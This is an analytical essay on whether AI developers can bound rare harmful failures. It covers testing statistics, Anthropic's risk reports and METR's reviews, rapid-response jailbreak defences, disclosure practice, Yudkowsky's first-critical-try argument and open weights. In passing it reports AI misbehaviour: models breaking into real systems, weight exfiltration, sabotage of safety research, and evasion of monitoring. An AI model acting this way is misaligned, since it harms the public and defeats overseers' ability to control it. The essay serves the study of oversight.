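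How many safe systems a filter rejects depends on the task and on the quality of the rules. Pérez-Acle tested very simple rules on small artificial systems for which he could work out every correct answer. The rules never allowed an unsafe system. As the systems grew from three states to five, the share of safe ones that the rules allowed fell from 71.9% to 47.3%. For a rule about keeping a secret, the share fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. More careful methods certified 98.2% of very short programs as safe without a mistake.

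Blocking dangerous steps may also leave an agent unable to finish its task safely. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls this the "verifier tax" and describes a study of agents carrying out transactions in which blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion. The survey found no method that was reliable, complete, scalable and faithful to the intended meaning while keeping the agent useful.

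A developer can therefore come closest to proving an absolute claim where users will tolerate many refusals and the forbidden outcome is easy to define. The DNA synthesiser is a good candidate because a laboratory can wait while a person reviews a refused order. A general-purpose assistant is a poor candidate because its users expect answers to unforeseen questions, and nobody has formally defined a harmful answer.

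## Whether testing can put a trustworthy bound on rare failures

Developers can rarely prove that a general-purpose assistant is harmless, so they usually have to claim that its rate of harmful failures is below some number. Critics object that this number may mean very little. The failures that matter most are rare, and a test with no failures shows only that they are not common.

### The rule of three

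Suppose testers attack a system n times without success. If every attempt has the same probability p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

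p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians apply the rule of three when n tests produce no successes. If the true success rate were higher than 3/n, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of getting that result.

In January 2026, Anthropic reported that 198,000 attempts on its defences had produced no universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, the success rate is at most about 1.5 in 100,000. If attackers made a hypothetical million attempts a day, up to about 15 could succeed. The true number might be zero, but the test is too small to show that. Testers would need three million attempts without a success to lower the bound to one success a day.

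One success would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, which here means from 1.5 to 2.4 in 100,000. A developer making a bounded claim could often accept the higher bound.

The rule also assumes that testers notice every success. If their judges miss 24% of successes, as Timm and colleagues' judges did, the bound rises to about 3.9/n. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that a count can depend on the search. The company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems, but it had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

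### Attackers who learn, choose and share

The rule of three works well for random sampling, such as a factory inspector picking light bulbs at random, but attackers choose their attempts deliberately and can learn from each failure.

Many attempts were probably also variations on the same ideas, since the testers in January averaged about 116 attempts an hour. If the 198,000 attempts contained only 500 different ideas, the bound would be 3/500, or 0.6% per idea. Attackers with 1,000 new ideas might then find up to six that worked.

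Suppose a filter fails on every request in one rare language, and one test request in ten million is in that language. Random testing would probably miss the weakness even after a million attempts. But an attacker who suspects the weakness could send requests only in that language, and every one would succeed. The attack success rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the system.

Once somebody publishes a working method, other attackers can copy it. If a tenth of the million daily attempts used a published universal jailbreak, about 100,000 would succeed each day instead of 15, until the developer blocked that jailbreak. The uplift model of Clymer and colleagues avoids part of this problem by measuring hours of effort instead of a rate per attempt, but it still depends on testers who resemble attackers.

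The rule remains useful for accidental failures, where users are not searching for a weakness, provided that the test requests resemble real ones.

### Three billion hours

Two papers from 1993 set out the classic limit on what testing can show. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA wrote *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini wrote *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Both considered software, such as that used in aviation, that should fail no more than about once in a billion hours.

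If a system fails at a rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives the rule of three for time:

T ≈ 3/λ

Testing for a rate of one failure per billion hours requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one system running continuously. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years without a failure.

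Butler and Finelli also considered systems that combine several separately written programs. If three programs each failed once in a thousand hours, and their failures were independent, all three would very rarely fail together. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a task, and testing whether joint failures are rare enough takes about as long as testing the whole system. A developer who multiplies the failure rate of a model's refusals by that of its classifiers also assumes independent failures, and has the same difficulty testing that assumption.

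The most popular AI services answer billions of requests a day, so their developers might collect three billion trials in a day or two. But someone or something must judge each answer, and the system must stay the same throughout. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours. Strictly, each update restarts the count from zero, so the quick corrections that make a bounded claim credible also make the bound harder to establish. A developer might argue that an update that only blocks more requests cannot make the system more dangerous. That may be true, but the argument has to rest on the system's design, because tests of the earlier version do not establish it.

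### What earlier evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a clean record should mean to someone who starts with no particular belief about the failure rate. After T hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is:

T / (T + t)

A system that has run for T hours without failing has only an even chance of running another T hours without failing. By the same reasoning, if 198,000 attacks have failed, there is an even chance that the next 198,000 will all fail too. At a million attempts a day, that second set would take less than five hours.

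Other evidence can improve these odds. Suppose engineers think a system is equally likely to have no weakness of a certain kind or to have one that each test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing. After 30,000 clean tests, the probability that the weakness exists falls from 50% to about 5%. But if each test has only a 1 in 10 million chance of exposing it, the same tests leave that probability at almost 50%.

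Evidence that a system has no very rare weaknesses therefore has to come mostly from sources other than testing. For example, a developer might have a proof that certain software blocks an action, or evidence that the training data never contained the dangerous material. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no practical amount of testing could justify confidence that a system fails at most once per billion hours unless the engineers were almost that confident beforehand.

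Developers of aircraft software instead follow strict standards for writing and checking programs. Barrett and colleagues call this an indirect assessment, because the probability comes from the standard the developer followed. They point out that no such standard exists for the most advanced AI systems.

### Forecasting failures that tests have not produced

Researchers can learn more from each test by measuring how close a model came to failing. A request that a model refuses 999 times in 1,000 looks safe if a tester sends it once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a request's "elicitation probability" as the probability that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. The paper uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to predict the highest in a much larger deployment.

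Their method converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The highest scores tend to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it. They can then use a test of 1,000 requests to predict the highest score among 100,000.

For the main experiment, the researchers chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a model write 100,000 requests about each. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to make forecasts, then compared the forecasts with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer instead of judging complete answers.

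The forecasts for the most dangerous request were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. When 900 requests were used to predict 90,000, the share rose to 86%. But the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler statistical method had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250, and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

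A best guess may be acceptable if it is too low about one time in three, but a 95% upper bound should be too low at most one time in 20. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. Their method addresses the difference in scale between testing and use, but not the problem of attackers who adapt by choosing where to probe. They did not test such attackers, or deployments whose requests differ in kind from those in the test.

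It also needs reliable elicitation probabilities, which take many samples to measure when harmful answers are rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the model's answers were randomly sampled 10,000 times per request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

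To avoid generating so many answers, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They sample from this version and correct for the difference:

estimated risk = average of h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if a judge model rates answer x harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model gives that answer, and q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version does. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a harmful answer, each occurrence of that answer counts as one-thousandth of a harmful answer.

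This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate risks of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The estimate will be too low, however, if the unsafe version hardly ever gives some kind of harmful answer that the original could give. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so a result for one wording is weak evidence of the risk in a deployment. They could still predict average and worst-case harm on new requests from a set of tested ones.

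### Confidence in the argument

A developer may measure a failure rate accurately and still be wrong about safety, for example because the tests covered the wrong kind of harm. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecaster. If 19 out of 20 of the forecaster's promises of sun have come true, people can be 95% confident in the next one, where the 95% describes the forecaster's record rather than the weather.

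Barrett and colleagues required about 99.3% confidence in each part of a seven-part argument to reach 95% confidence in the whole. They got the same result by multiplying the confidences and by adding up the doubts, since seven doubts of 0.7% come to 4.9%. Adding gives an upper limit on the total doubt even if the parts are not independent, so the result does not depend on assuming independence.

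Each part still needs a confidence estimate. Barrett and colleagues propose a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts makes estimates, compares reasons and revises. Their version replaces the experts with language models, so that outsiders can repeat the process and read the reasoning. Repeatable estimates can still be wrong, and similar models may make the same mistakes.

Separate arguments for the same conclusion could help more. If three independent arguments each had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be 1 in 1,000. Anthropic had hoped to use this approach to argue that its models could not commit sabotage, did not intend to, and would be caught if they tried. Bowman (2025), an Anthropic researcher, explains in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* why this did not work for Claude Opus 4. Unmonitored models could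 already do "a lot of quite scary things", the company could not rule out rare lapses in behaviour, and its monitoring was incomplete. Bowman said the company chose the weaker term "risk report" partly because AI safety lacks the decades of frequency statistics behind safety cases in other fields.

Goemans and colleagues avoided a numerical threshold for a similar reason and called a verbal one the most intellectually honest choice, though they concede that it leaves a lot of room for interpretation. A verbal threshold also makes it harder to check their template's assumption that several acceptable risks add up to an acceptable total.

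### The wording of Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states its conclusions in words rather than numbers. Its longest argument concerns misalignment, which here means a model reasoning or acting in ways that a fully informed person would find clearly objectionable. The company considers eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model copying its own weights to outside computers or sabotaging safety research.

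Anthropic divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that is pervasive, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. It treats each kind as a product:

risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm not prevented

A post on the forum LessWrong, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, matches the verbal ratings to these factors:

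| Kind of misalignment | Probability that it exists | Expected harm if it does | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | Not stated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low when combined with harm | Low when combined with probability | Low |

The middle row comes from the claims that such misalignment is "very unlikely" and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Neither phrase has an obvious numerical meaning. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very unlikely" for any probability up to 10%. One reader might take the phrases to mean a 10% chance that the misalignment exists and a 40% chance that nobody prevents the harm, which multiply to 4%. Another might take them to mean 0.1% and 20%, which multiply to 0.02%. Both readers would accept the same claims, but their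 estimates of the risk would differ by a factor of 200.

The factors also depend on one another. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that any pervasive misalignment would have escaped detection, so the company would probably not have prevented the harm. Anthropic rates mitigation in this case only "somewhat likely", which partly allows for the objection. Zvi also notes that many of the claims rely on Claim 1, that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get round oversight without being noticed. If that claim is false, the absence of observed misbehaviour is much weaker evidence, and several ratings would be wrong for the same reason.

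Anthropic's own argument supported a rating of "very low" for the covered risk, the same as in February, but the company rated it "low" because uncertainty had increased. Though cautious, this rating combines the size of the risk with doubt about the argument, which Barrett and colleagues recommend keeping separate. If the rating later changes from "low" to "very low", a reader won't be able to tell whether the model is safer or the argument is better. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident than before about Model 2, an unreleased internal model, because the company's most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in capability.

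A verbal rating does not show how much evidence supports it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap in Anthropic's safeguards that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Suppose a company reviewed such a gap by reading 30 randomly chosen conversations and found nothing harmful. By the rule of three, up to about 10% of all conversations could still be harmful, so the company would need other evidence before it called serious harm "very unlikely".

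### What METR found wrong

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed parts of the August report. Its most specific objection concerns the risk that AI will speed up AI research and development (R&D) more than people can manage. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

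The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the company considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

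The public sentence may have been true, but it left out the most important fact, which was how little room remained below the threshold. METR had also reviewed this part of the February report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions about the report.

METR's check of the misalignment argument was more limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

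### Making the wording checkable

METR could dispute the claim about research speed because the claim contained a number. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold in Anthropic's policy is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Even with a number, the words "expect" and "plausibly" leave room for disagreement, but people can argue about specific evidence.

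Anthropic could do something similar for its other claims by publishing a range of probabilities for each phrase. The IPCC's scale would be too coarse, because a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 0.01% chance call for very different decisions. The company could also state its confidence in each estimate separately and say what observation would make it change the rating.

Parts of the argument can be tested directly. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably need several attempts to cause harm, that monitoring would cover many of them, and that staff would detect at least one and then prevent the harm. Staff could plant harmless imitations of such attempts. If monitoring caught all of 300 planted attempts, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1% on the miss rate for attempts of that kind. A capable model's attempts might be harder to notice than the imitations,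 so a separate team should design the imitations and keep the details from the people who run the monitoring.

A developer that forecasts catastrophes has no long record of them to check its forecasts against, but it could also forecast smaller events, such as whether a model will gain unauthorised access to an outside system in the next six months. After several reports, readers could see whether events the developer rated at 10% had happened about one time in ten. A bad record would be a strong reason to distrust its estimates for much rarer events, though a good record would not prove those estimates right.

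Outsiders also need to see the evidence. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but must take METR's word for what the missing evidence showed.

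## Whether failures can be corrected before they do serious harm

Even a well-measured failure rate supports only part of a bounded claim. The claim also includes a commitment to find and correct failures, which protects people only if the failures are corrected before they cause harm.

### The timing condition

If a single attacker has a working jailbreak, the developer can fix it in time only if n + d < ℓ, where n is the time until the developer notices the jailbreak, d is the time the developer then takes to fix it, and ℓ is the time the attacker needs to cause serious harm. The one-month grace period relies on this condition.

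Suppose six serious jailbreaks appear in a year, and each works for 15 days before the developer closes it. Attackers then have a way in on 90 days of the year, or about a quarter of the time. If the developer closes each one in two days, the total falls to 12 days, or about 3%. (Some of the openings would probably overlap, which would lower the first figure to about 22%.)

The significance of these percentages depends on how long an attacker needs the system's help. An attacker who needs 20 days of help cannot finish during one 15-day opening, but can keep the answers and finish during the next. With two-day openings, the same attacker would get only 12 days of help in the year. An attacker who needs three hours can finish during an opening of either length, so quicker fixes only lower the chance that the system is open when the attacker needs it.

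A developer can also meet the condition on average and still fail often. Suppose it takes two days on average to notice and fix a jailbreak, while attackers need ten days to do harm. If both times vary randomly in the way that waiting times often do (an exponential distribution), the chance that the harm comes first is:

(1/10) ÷ (1/10 + 1/2) = 1/6

If someone intent on serious harm obtains each of the six jailbreaks, the chance that harm occurs before the fix at least once in the year is 1 − (5/6)⁶, or about 67%. A safety case therefore needs to include the developer's slowest fix times as well as its average fix time.

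The number of jailbreaks a year depends partly on how quickly attackers find a new one after each fix. If finding one takes g days, and noticing and fixing it takes f days, the system is open for this share of the time:

f / (f + g)

If attackers find six jailbreaks a year and each is fixed in two days, they need about 59 days to find each new one. AISI's experts jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours. An attacker who could always find a new jailbreak that quickly would have a working one 89% of the time, even with two-day fixes. Most attackers are slower than AISI's experts, but the formula shows that fixing jailbreaks quickly is not enough. A good fix also makes the next jailbreak harder to find.

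### Learning from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few. The researchers ran six known attack strategies against GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each with a filter that checked incoming requests. They also prepared an altered version of each strategy to imitate attackers who modify a method after the developer has blocked it.

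They then gave each of five defences one or more examples of successful jailbreaks from each strategy. All five defences used "jailbreak proliferation", in which another language model writes variations on an observed jailbreak, aimed at different harmful requests. In this case, it wrote 1,000 variations per strategy.

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned filter | The developer retrains the filter on the examples | Largest reduction on both similar and altered attacks |
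| Text patterns | A model writes search patterns that match the examples | More than a 15-fold reduction on similar attacks after one example, but clearly weaker on altered ones |
| Similarity classifier | A simple classifier judges each request from a numerical summary of its text | Also clearly weaker on altered attacks |
| Examples in the filter's prompt | The filter receives the five most similar known jailbreaks with each request | Lost less of its effect on altered attacks |
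| Protective suffix | A model writes text that the system adds to users' requests | Sometimes did better on altered attacks, but gained little from extra variations |

With one example of each attack strategy, the fine-tuned filter cut the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6% and of altered ones by 93.6%. It refused only slightly more ordinary requests than before, but the researchers measured this on requests from the same collection they had used in its training.

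Much of the improvement came from the variations. When Peng and colleagues retrained the filter on the observed examples alone, about 12% of attacks still succeeded across the two test sets. With 1,000 variations per strategy, about 1.3% did. A developer could therefore improve its fixes by spending more on computing, without waiting for more attacks.

The benchmark counts examples rather than hours, so it does not measure n or d. It also assumes that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after the user has received the answer. The altered attacks were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could study the updated filter. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who knew how the defence worked might design new methods around it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues later broke most of 12 published defences by adapting their attacks, so the 15-fold figure is probably too optimistic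 for a determined attacker.

### Repairs in practice

Developers have since adopted versions of the idea. When Anthropic introduced its third level of protections in May 2025, it said it would respond to new jailbreaks by generating similar ones and training a new classifier on them. OpenAI uses a model called GPT-Red to find attacks and trains other models to resist those attacks and similar ones.

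In the MIT Technology Review article *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, the independent researcher Jasmine Cui objects that such training amounts to giving models a list of things not to do, and that no list is exhaustive. Cui compares it to Bart Simpson writing lines on the blackboard and then misbehaving anyway. Peng and colleagues' results partly answer this objection, because their filter blocked most altered attacks that were not on any list. But some got through, and the benchmark contained no entirely new attack strategies.

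Developers can often respond quickly. *ACL 2025 Tutorial LLM Guardrails Security LLMSec* (2025) notes that ChatGPT's defences change within days of some weaknesses becoming known, because OpenAI can change the software around the model. OpenAI also blocked the universal jailbreaks that AISI reported in GPT-5.6, but AISI found others in each round of testing. A developer can therefore usually block a particular jailbreak once it knows about it, but it is much less certain that it can block jailbreaks faster than attackers find new ones.

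### How failures reach developers

A developer may discover a jailbreak through its own monitoring or red team, or an outsider may report it. Many developers of ordinary software pay outsiders for reports of flaws through bug bounties. They also follow a custom called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder waits a few months before publishing a flaw, which gives the developer time to fix it and a reason to hurry.

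Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that AI companies have not adopted this custom. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. Despite its contacts at these companies, they write, FAR.AI finds that companies dispute how severe a jailbreak is, decide alone how long a fix will take, and do not promise to act on a report. For a bounded claim, this means the developer sets d, judges which failures count, and is often the only party that knows whether it kept its promise.

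In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Their bounty programs for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks are open only to selected researchers, who must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. It is unclear whether the agreements let a researcher warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

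Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or have no such programme. Google's reason is that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, pointing out that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

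Companies may have a legal reason to stay silent about a known risk, since a record of it could help someone who later sues them for negligence. Publicity can push them to be more open. After the dispute over Fable 5's cyber capabilities, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks. It does not pay researchers, but it lets them tell other affected companies and does not require a non-disclosure agreement.

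Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house to receive reports, grade them by a common standard, tell every affected company at once and set a limited period of secrecy. It would also publish how long each company takes to fix jailbreaks in each of its models, so that outsiders could check a developer's promised d against its record. The clearing house would follow the example of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC. The tool depends on AI companies choosing to take part.

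### A jailbreak marked as resolved

CERT/CC has already handled some jailbreaks. One, known as Inception, worked with almost identical wording on products from several companies. CERT/CC's advisory, which The Hacker News (2025) reported in April 2025, listed ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and DeepSeek among those affected. CERT/CC considered the jailbreak low in severity on its own and said that vendors had changed their services to prevent it.

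iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek report published on 5 December that links to an article in IEEE Spectrum as its source, describes a later test. A security researcher had told Anthropic about two jailbreaks that worked on Claude, including Inception, and the company had marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's initial public offering, the researcher tried Inception again and found that exactly the same prompts still worked. The researcher also said that Anthropic had not replied to his messages.

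This is one person's account, and it does not establish that the jailbreak worked throughout. Anthropic may have fixed the version of Claude in use at the time, then lost the fix when it replaced the model. Software engineers guard against this with regression tests, which check each new version for every old failure. Some of the information the researcher obtained through jailbreaks, such as recipes for petrol bombs, is also easy to find elsewhere.

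If the account is accurate, though, Anthropic had recorded the failure as closed while attackers could still use it. A developer that stops the clock when it marks a report as resolved could claim a d of a few days for a jailbreak that works a year later. A better rule would stop the clock when someone outside the team responsible has tried the jailbreak again and failed, and restart it if the jailbreak ever works on a later version.

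### The first critical try

Everything so far assumes that a failure leaves people able to correct the next one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that with sufficiently powerful AI it will not. His *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) says that people must get alignment, the task of giving an AI system the goals its developers intend, right on the "first critical try". The argument can be set out in four steps:

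1. Engineers normally make new technology safe by building it, watching it fail and improving it.
2. An AI system with goals its developers did not intend is survivable while it is too weak to overpower them. Above some level of capability, it could kill everyone or prevent anyone from changing it.
3. Developers can therefore learn from failures only below that level. A method that works there may stop working above it, because the system will have new abilities and new opportunities.
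4. The first time that a developer operates a system above the level, its methods must already work. If they do not, nobody will be able to try again.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe for years on the ground, but they cannot reach it for repairs once it is in space, where conditions are different.

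On this argument, a promise to correct failures adds nothing to safety at that level, even if the first failure is not certain. Suppose a developer sets T at 100 expected deaths a year. An event that would kill all eight billion people would then need a probability below about 1 in 80 million a year. The length of the grace period does not affect this figure, and no feasible amount of testing could show that the probability is that low. A bounded claim about such an event is very close to a claim that the event will not happen.

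Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that people must succeed on the first critical try, but argues that they can learn useful things from earlier experiments and failures. For example, researchers can deliberately create weaker systems with bad goals and test whether their methods detect those goals. He also concedes that nothing forces developers to solve the problems such experiments reveal before building more powerful systems.

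The main question is how much evidence from weaker systems tells us about stronger ones. If capability grows gradually, each system will be only slightly more capable than the last, and a method is less likely to fail without warning. If capability grows in jumps, or if a system behaves well only until it is strong enough to get away with behaving badly, success with weaker systems could be misleading. In either case, a developer's record of quick repairs is not direct evidence that it could correct a catastrophic failure, because every repair in that record followed a failure that people survived.

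### Harms that take hours

Some harms that fall well short of extinction also happen too fast to correct. On 25 January 2003, the Slammer computer worm infected more than 90% of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes (Moore, Paxson et al., *Inside the Slammer Worm*, 2003). Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw it exploited six months earlier, but many people had not installed it.

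A developer that runs a model on its own computers can update it for every user at once, which makes failures easier to correct. But even daily updates may be too slow. With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to break into AISI's hardest practice network, which had no active defenders. An attacker who jailbroke a similar model just after a daily update could finish an attack of that length before the next update.

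When a developer closes a jailbreak, attackers keep the answers they already have. This matters little if they need months of further advice, but a great deal if a single answer was all they needed.

Clymer and colleagues exclude fast harms from their safety case because a developer probably could not update its safeguards quickly enough. Peng and colleagues likewise say that rapid response may be inadequate where a single answer can directly cause substantial harm. Rapid response is more promising where attackers need a long series of exchanges, or where people tend to try a new jailbreak on minor requests before dangerous ones, because the developer then has a warning.

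Defenders of bounded claims can reply that a developer can stop one attack without repairing the whole system. Software can suspend an account within seconds of detecting suspicious activity, while engineers spend days on a general fix. Suspending the account could be fast enough to stop an attack that takes 15 hours, if monitoring detects it. It would not help with an answer that does its damage as soon as the attacker reads it.

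### Failures nobody notices

If a developer never notices a jailbreak, n has no limit and a fast repair team makes no difference. Suppose five of the six jailbreaks in the earlier example each last two days, while criminals keep the sixth secret all year. The system is then open all year, but the developer would still record an average of two days because it can count only the failures it knows about.

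Attackers have good reason to keep jailbreaks secret, since a reported jailbreak soon stops working, but they may still share them with each other. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Developers can also overlook failures they caused themselves. The gap in Anthropic's safeguards for contractors' conversations lasted about 11 months.

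A developer can estimate how many failures it is missing by a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose two red teams work separately. One finds 20 jailbreaks, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's jailbreaks, which suggests that it finds about half of all those that exist. The estimated total is therefore:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

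The teams have found 25 different jailbreaks between them, so about five remain. The estimate will be too low if the teams think alike and so miss the same jailbreaks. It is even less informative about attackers with methods that neither team would consider. But it gives reviewers a number for undiscovered failures, which an average repair time omits.

### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer correct failures in the copies people download. It also cannot see how people use those copies, so it may never learn of a failure. It can publish an improved version, but attackers can keep using the old one. Unlike the owners of computers vulnerable to Slammer, who had a reason to install the fix, people who want to misuse a model have good reason to avoid the improved version.

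The developer can't correct copies that people have already downloaded, so d in the timing condition is infinite for those copies. The developer can still claim a bound on expected harm, but the bound has to hold for as long as anyone has a copy, and the claim can't rely on later repair. The developer of a closed model is in the same position if someone steals its weights.

Supporters of open weights answer that an open model should be judged by the risk it adds beyond closed models and existing tools such as web search. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues call this marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and found that research at the time was not sufficient to measure it for many kinds of misuse. The supporters' argument has some force when an attacker can find a universal jailbreak for a leading closed model for $58, as Timm and colleagues estimated for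 Grok 4.5, but the developer of a closed model can still block the jailbreak later.

Society can also correct its own weaknesses instead of the model's. Clymer and colleagues give the example of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, which encouraged the use of AI to find and fix software flaws quickly. Such fixes protect people from both open and closed models. But everyone who owns a vulnerable system then has to apply them before serious harm occurs, and some owners take a long time to act, as they did with Slammer.

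### The case for withholding a model

People who think correction would come too late want developers to decide earlier, while they can still choose not to release the model or not to build it. These two options differ in what can still be corrected.

| Decision | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | Anyone | Nothing about existing copies |
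| Offer a public service | Anyone with an account | Repair safeguards, ban users or end access |
| Serve approved users only | People whom the developer has checked | The same, with fewer users to watch |
| Keep the model internal | The developer's staff | Stop using it, if the model has not acted irreversibly or escaped control |
| Do not train the model | Nobody | No correction is needed |

A general argument for waiting comes from economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that an irreversible decision has an extra disadvantage when better information is expected later, because it removes the chance to act on that information. They were writing about decisions such as developing a natural area, but the reasoning also applies to publishing a model's weights.

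Suppose publishing an open model would bring $5 million of benefit in each of two years, but there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous and would cause $60 million of harm. If the developer publishes now, the expected gain is $10 million minus $6 million, or $4 million. If it spends the first year testing the model, and the tests always reveal the danger, it has a 90% chance of publishing in the second year, for an expected gain of $4.5 million. Waiting is better, even though publishing now also has a positive expected value.

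With these figures, waiting is better only if the tests catch more than about 91% of dangerous models. If they caught only half, the expected gain from waiting would fall to $1.75 million, and publishing at once would be better. If the possible harm were much larger, publishing in either year would have a negative expected value, and the developer should withhold the model until it had better evidence.

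OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. It published a small version in February, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Although GPT-2 was far too weak to test the argument seriously, the staging left the release of the full model, which could not be undone, until last.

Withholding a model from the public does not address Yudkowsky's concern, because a system with bad goals could do harm from inside the company. In a 2023 TIME article, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. His book with Soares also calls for an international agreement. They argue that one company's restraint is not enough, because the danger comes from whoever first builds such a system.

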